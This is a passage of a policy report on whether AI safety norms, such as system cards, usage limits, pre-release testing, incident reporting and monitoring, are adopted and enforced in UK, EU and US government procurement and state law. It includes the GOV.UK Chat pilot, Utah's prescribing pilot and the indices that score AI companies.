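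By their own terms, these agreements are voluntary and not legally binding. OpenAI's is especially loose, since it introduces much of the possible work with the words "may include". Google DeepMind's is the most specific. It describes priority access to the company's models for the AI Security Institute and to its science tools for British researchers. The agreement runs for 36 months, but the company could withdraw that access at any time without breaking a contract.

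City AM's *Labour’s OpenAI deal lacks transparency* reported criticism that OpenAI's agreement with the government has no enforcement mechanism. That criticism is fair if the government presents the agreement as a safeguard. But a non-binding agreement also leaves the government free to buy from other companies, and Google DeepMind's agreement states that signing it will neither help nor harm the company in future procurement competitions. Any binding duties would have to come from a purchase contract, data protection law or another statute.

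Tech Policy Press' *UK deepens dependence on US tech with new OpenAI partnership* raises a more practical worry, that these deals tie British institutions to a few American firms. Anthropic is helping to build an assistant for job seekers on GOV.UK, the government's website, and says it wants civil servants to be able to maintain it independently, which would reduce the government's dependence on Anthropic's engineers. But the assistant would still run on Claude, so the government would need to know how well it worked with another company's model.

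GOV.UK Chat, a separate assistant that answers questions from official guidance, shows what the government does without a binding safety agreement. The Government Digital Service's public record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes a Claude model running in the government's Amazon cloud account. Anthropic gave advice and engineering support. The government's team wrote its own test questions, red-teamed the product and added a second check that can block a poor answer before the user sees it. The AI Security Institute tested whether people could trick the assistant into misbehaving and found it resilient but not impossible to break.

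Two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat then drew about 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 people. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that all 508 attempts to get round the safeguards failed. The assistant reached 90% accuracy, up from 76% in the earliest tests, and answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

At those rates, the assistant's caution would leave about 120 of every 1,000 suitable questions unanswered. If the accuracy score applies to the 880 it did answer, about 88 of those answers would fall short, often because they covered only part of the question. People would therefore get no answer somewhat more often than a flawed one. In the first pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their questions. The team changed the assistant to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which is better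 than telling it to guess. The 88% answer rate already reflects that change.

The GOV.UK Chat record exists because of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies explain what an algorithm does, who supplied it and how they manage its risks. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 36 new records over several months, 26 from central government bodies and 10 from devolved and local ones. The total later reached 125, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, and departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all relevant tools they had identified by March. The target excluded departments' attached public bodies, many of which deal directly with the public.

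The records are useful to other buyers because they describe a whole service. A council that wants its own chatbot can learn from the GOV.UK Chat record how the team filtered personal data and which version of Claude it used. Anthropic's system card wouldn't include either detail. But each record describes a service only at one point in time. The GOV.UK Chat record covers a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. By March 2026, the team was preparing to open the service to everyone with the GOV.UK app.

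### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers have model contract clauses for AI that would turn some of these practices into contract duties. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission published an updated set in March 2025. One version covers systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets benefits, and a lighter version covers other systems.

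The high-risk version requires a supplier to manage risks throughout the contract, document the system, keep logs, allow human oversight and meet agreed standards of accuracy and security. The supplier must also cooperate with audits and help the public body explain how the system reached a particular decision. A benefits office could use these clauses to demand records after a claim was wrongly rejected. If the system used a language model, any explanation of its decision would have the same limits that GSA acknowledged in its clause.

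The clauses bind a supplier only if a buyer chooses to put them in a contract. They leave matters such as price and liability to the rest of the agreement, so a buyer who copied them without adding a remedy could have little means of enforcing the detailed duties they set out. An integrator supplying the system would need matching terms from the lab, a difficulty American contractors also face.

These clauses grew out of standard terms that the city of Amsterdam began developing in 2018 for buying algorithms, before labs sold access to large language models. A lab that wants European public customers may therefore have to adapt its documents to a standard that buyers wrote.

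### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah closely resembles staged release. On 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and a weekly sample after that. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

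OpenAI also released GPT-2 in steps, but with a larger model each time, whereas Utah keeps the task the same and reduces supervision as the AI builds up a record. Hospitals do much the same with doctors. A colleague may watch a surgeon's first few operations with a new technique and review the next ones from the notes before the hospital relies on periodic checks. Trainee doctors also gain independence gradually.

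No public evidence links Utah's schedule to a lab's release policy, whether through a citation, shared wording or a person who moved between them. Medicine is the more likely source. GOV.UK Chat's gradual release may not have come from the labs either, since the Government Digital Service was putting new services through alpha and beta stages years before GPT-2. People in several fields seem to have adopted gradual release independently.

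Utah's schedule provides less assurance than it may seem to. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that the first 500 patients would include no such mistake, so physicians could easily finish the second stage without finding one. After that, a weekly sample would catch only some of the errors. The short list of skin treatments probably protects patients more than the reviews do, because it limits how much harm a mistake can cause.

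The medical model also doesn't handle software updates well, because a company can replace its AI model overnight, while a surgeon who has done 500 operations is still the same surgeon the next day. M-25-21 requires federal agencies to plan a new assessment after any significant modification. A state could similarly send a prescribing AI back to the first stage, with a physician approving every prescription, whenever the company makes a major change to the model.

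## Checking whether a norm is followed after it is adopted

Many of the labs' norms now appear in contracts, military policy and guidance for infrastructure operators. To judge whether one of them works, an outsider can find its text, find evidence that people follow it, identify who can act on a breach, and look for a case in which someone has done so.

### Four steps for judging adoption

| Step | Good evidence | Weak evidence | What defence secrecy hides |
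|---|---|---|---|
| Find the text | The signed contract, its amendments and the exact version of any policy it adopts | A press release or a lab's summary | Redacted sections, such as OpenAI's "System Oversight" terms |
| Find evidence of practice | Dated test results, logs, notices and corrections | A completed form or a general statement of compliance | Prompts, logs and tests on classified tasks |
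| Find who can act | A named official with the power, information and staff to do it | A promise of "appropriate oversight" | Which office reviews flagged requests |
| Find a case | A suspension, a withheld payment, a refused approval or a fine | A clause that threatens one of these | Incidents that units report only to their superiors |

GSA's rule on weakened safeguards is a good example because its text is public. The seven-day notices it requires would be evidence of what happens in practice, especially if they showed when the contractor found the change and how the agency responded. The agency's power to suspend the system satisfies the third step. The clause took effect only on 19 October, so having no suspensions by early December would mean little. Two years without a notice would be more worrying, because labs change their models often and some changes will probably weaken a safeguard.

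How the enforcer learned of the breach also matters. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance passes all four steps, since the company cut off some of the Israeli unit's services. But it acted only after press reports, so the case is good evidence that Microsoft will enforce its rule, but not that it can detect a breach.

Published documents are incomplete even in civilian work. Crowell & Moring noted that GSA's June draft did not require contractors to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should keep many safety details confidential. But they warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results, which is one reason they want independent audits.

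Outsiders have learned much of what they know about defence work from lawsuits, such as Anthropic's in California and The Intercept's suit to obtain the labs' contracts. Budgets, court rulings and inspectors' reports can show whether the Pentagon has the staff and authority to enforce a rule, but they seldom show what officers asked a model to do. The fair score for most military practice is therefore "unknown".

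### The labs' record on their own promises

Three studies have scored AI companies on their published practices. None of them examined how a government customer used a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on eight promises that companies began making in 2023, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and public reporting. It splits the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judges each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

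A company with a low score in this study may have kept its commitment without disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, but half of them didn't make models that produce either and got the points automatically. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments.

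The study also has conflicting scores for how well Palantir protects model weights, which matters to anyone buying Maven. Palantir scores zero in the text but gets full marks in the detailed tables. This discrepancy alone explains why the paper reports the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 23% in another.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's, with help from an AI agent. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

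Every company disclosed which uses it allows and forbids, but they disclosed much less about what happens after release. They averaged 43% on monitoring and 29% on a group of indicators about a model's impact, one of which is whether the company discloses the model's five largest government contracts. Anthropic earned all five points on usage policies, including those for explaining how it enforces its policy and publishing enforcement statistics. xAI, now a Pentagon supplier, scored zero on monitoring. The score measures disclosure, so xAI may monitor its models without saying so.

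The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many of the new ones are stricter, and the list of companies changed. Some declines were real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores also depend on effort, since companies gained about ten points on average by responding to the researchers' first draft. If a contract forbids a disclosure, a company can generally earn the point by explaining that, which is fair to the company but tells a buyer nothing about the hidden practice.

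The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to assessing safety itself. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, including survey answers from five of the companies. No company scored above a C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. They also found that OpenAI had finished some outside testing only after its own staff were using the model widely. Testing before public release can therefore come too late to catch problems inside the company.

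| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 2.01 |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | 0.65 |

The AI Safety Index depends more on opinion than the other two studies do. Reviewers chose how to weigh the indicators, not all of them graded every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades private. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got an F, objected that the index penalises open models, whose users add their own controls. That is a reasonable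 defence of weak monitoring, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no published safety framework.

The institute added an indicator on military use this year, but it says the reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. They criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the Minab school strike, though Claude's part in that strike, if any, remains unknown. Reviewers have more to criticise in a company in a public dispute than in one whose contracts stay secret, so a military buyer should not use this grade to compare suppliers.

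### Laws that make safety frameworks enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act legally require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The states can penalise a developer that doesn't, even if no customer has written the framework into a contract.

The California law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. It is unclear how far California has used these powers, so the law's first year does not yet show whether enforcement works.

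New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot yet have penalised anyone under it. Large developers will have to write, publish and follow plans that explain how they assess and reduce risks, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. They must also promptly report serious safety and security concerns. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

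EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's new unit will enforce the act, while a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee incident reports. Registration is already open, and large developers must complete it by 1 January. The department can also issue rules and charge fees. Government Technology's *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards* adds that the oversight office will publish annual reports, which should make it easier to see whether companies comply.

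The attorney general, Letitia James, announced the second office on 17 November. Her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit will lead enforcement of the act and help investigate other harms, such as chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). In September, James had asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Such reports could matter a great deal, because an employee may know that a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

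A vague framework will still be hard to enforce. An investigator can check the dates if a lab promises to repeat a test every six months, but has to challenge the lab's own judgment if it promises to keep risk "acceptable". The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, which suggests that the first successful cases may concern missed deadlines, false statements or unreported incidents. Independent audits could help with harder judgments, such as whether a risk is acceptable. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up work on a system for such audits, according to StateScoop.

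It is also unclear whether either law applies to a model built only for government, such as Claude Gov. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A lab could use that exclusion to argue that its framework need not cover some military uses, though the model might still pose other risks the law covers, such as theft. Federal politics adds uncertainty because President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in 2025 and a draft bill in Congress would override them.

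Even if both laws survive, they won't give a federal agency a remedy of its own. New York could fine a lab for skipping a safety test, but an agency that bought the model would still need a contract term to suspend it or recover money.

### How adoption fails

Sometimes a vendor files a document and nobody reads it. The clearest sign is that the system card on file describes a different version of the model from the one in use. Another is a contradiction in the record that nobody objected to, as when NASA claimed proper guardrails while its inventory listed an unfinished review. An outsider can also ask what questions the agency sent back to the vendor, since an official who had read a long system card closely would probably have at least one.

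There may also be nobody to test whether a duty is being met. Signs of this include thin budgets and staffing lists, and systems approved without any test results. State governments are at risk. In a November survey described by StateScoop, at least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI, but 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Repeated passes are not reassuring if the testers had no time to design a difficult test.

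Some limits are hard to enforce because nobody can see a breach, so a report of zero violations is weak evidence that they are being followed. Suppose officials send a model 200,000 prompts a month and 40 of them break a surveillance limit. A reviewer who reads 500 prompts at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of the 40, and would have to read about 15,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading the 500 prompts that a classifier scores as riskiest could work much better, provided that the classifier recognises this kind of surveillance. A clean record is therefore a warning sign when there is no reviewer or the reviewer reads only a small random sample.

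Other rules disappear when a contract is renewed. Comparing the old and new contracts will usually reveal this, but only if the reader also compares the policies they cite, because the text at a web link can change while the link stays the same. A change of vendor can also remove a rule, even if no one deletes any text, as happened to Anthropic's two limits in Maven. A buyer that wants to keep a limit should record it separately from any vendor's policy and check it whenever the vendor, model or contract changes.

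### Scores for five norms

The scores below describe the United States in early December 2026. "In enforcement" means someone can act on a breach, whether or not anyone has. "Partly" covers rules that are voluntary, apply only to some systems or depend on information the enforcer may not get.

| Norm | Where | In text | In practice | In enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Civilian agencies | Yes: OMB tells agencies to request them | Unknown: whether officials read them | Partly: the Energy Department can withhold payment |
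| | Military | Partly: OMB only encourages them for national security systems | Unknown: labs brief the Pentagon in private | Unknown: the government redacts key terms |
| | Infrastructure | Partly: voluntary guidance asks suppliers for similar facts | Unknown: operators needn't report | Partly: only if the operator's contract has a remedy |
| Usage limits | Civilian agencies | Partly: GSA's clause overrides conflicting vendor policies | Unknown: vendors have limited access to government data | Partly: filters may block a use, but the contract prevails |
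| | Military | Partly: OpenAI's published limits mostly depend on existing law | Unknown: prompts and logs are secret | Partly: OpenAI says it can block requests; Google reportedly has no veto |
| | Infrastructure | Partly: guidance advises against language models for safety decisions | Unknown: operators needn't report | No: the guidance is voluntary |
| Testing before release | Civilian agencies | Yes: OMB requires it before agencies use high-impact AI | Partly: records were uneven at the April deadline | Partly: agencies police themselves |
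| | Military | Yes: a Pentagon directive requires it for autonomous weapons | Partly: the Pentagon tested Claude, but has cut its testing staff | Partly: officials can refuse approval or waive the review |
| | Infrastructure | Partly: guidance recommends trials away from the live plant | Unknown: operators needn't report | No: the guidance is voluntary |
| Incident reporting | Civilian agencies | Yes: GSA's clause sets deadlines | Unknown: the clause is too new | Partly: agencies can suspend a system once they learn of a problem |
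| | Military | Partly: mistakes go up the chain of command; a shared repository is only a proposal | Unknown: reports are secret | Unknown: outcomes are secret |
| | Infrastructure | Partly: guidance asks developers to warn customers about bad advice | Unknown: operators needn't report | Unknown: other rules vary by sector |
| Monitoring | Civilian agencies | Yes: OMB requires it for high-impact AI | Partly: some agencies were still building it in April | Partly: inspectors can expose gaps, but agencies must fix them |
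| | Military | Partly: the 2020 principles call for auditable AI | Unknown: who reads the risk scores | Partly: Pentagon staff can act, but a lab may see nothing |
| | Infrastructure | Partly: the 2024 framework asks operators to share performance results | Unknown: operators needn't report | Partly: operators can switch a product off if its maker allows it |

Some of the unknowns would be easy to resolve. Civilian agencies could publish a yearly count of the notices they received and the systems they suspended, without revealing any government data. The Pentagon's inspector general could report how many high risk scores staff reviewed and how many led to action, without releasing any prompts. An infrastructure group such as WaterISAC could ask its members each year whether they have tested their AI products and practised running without them.
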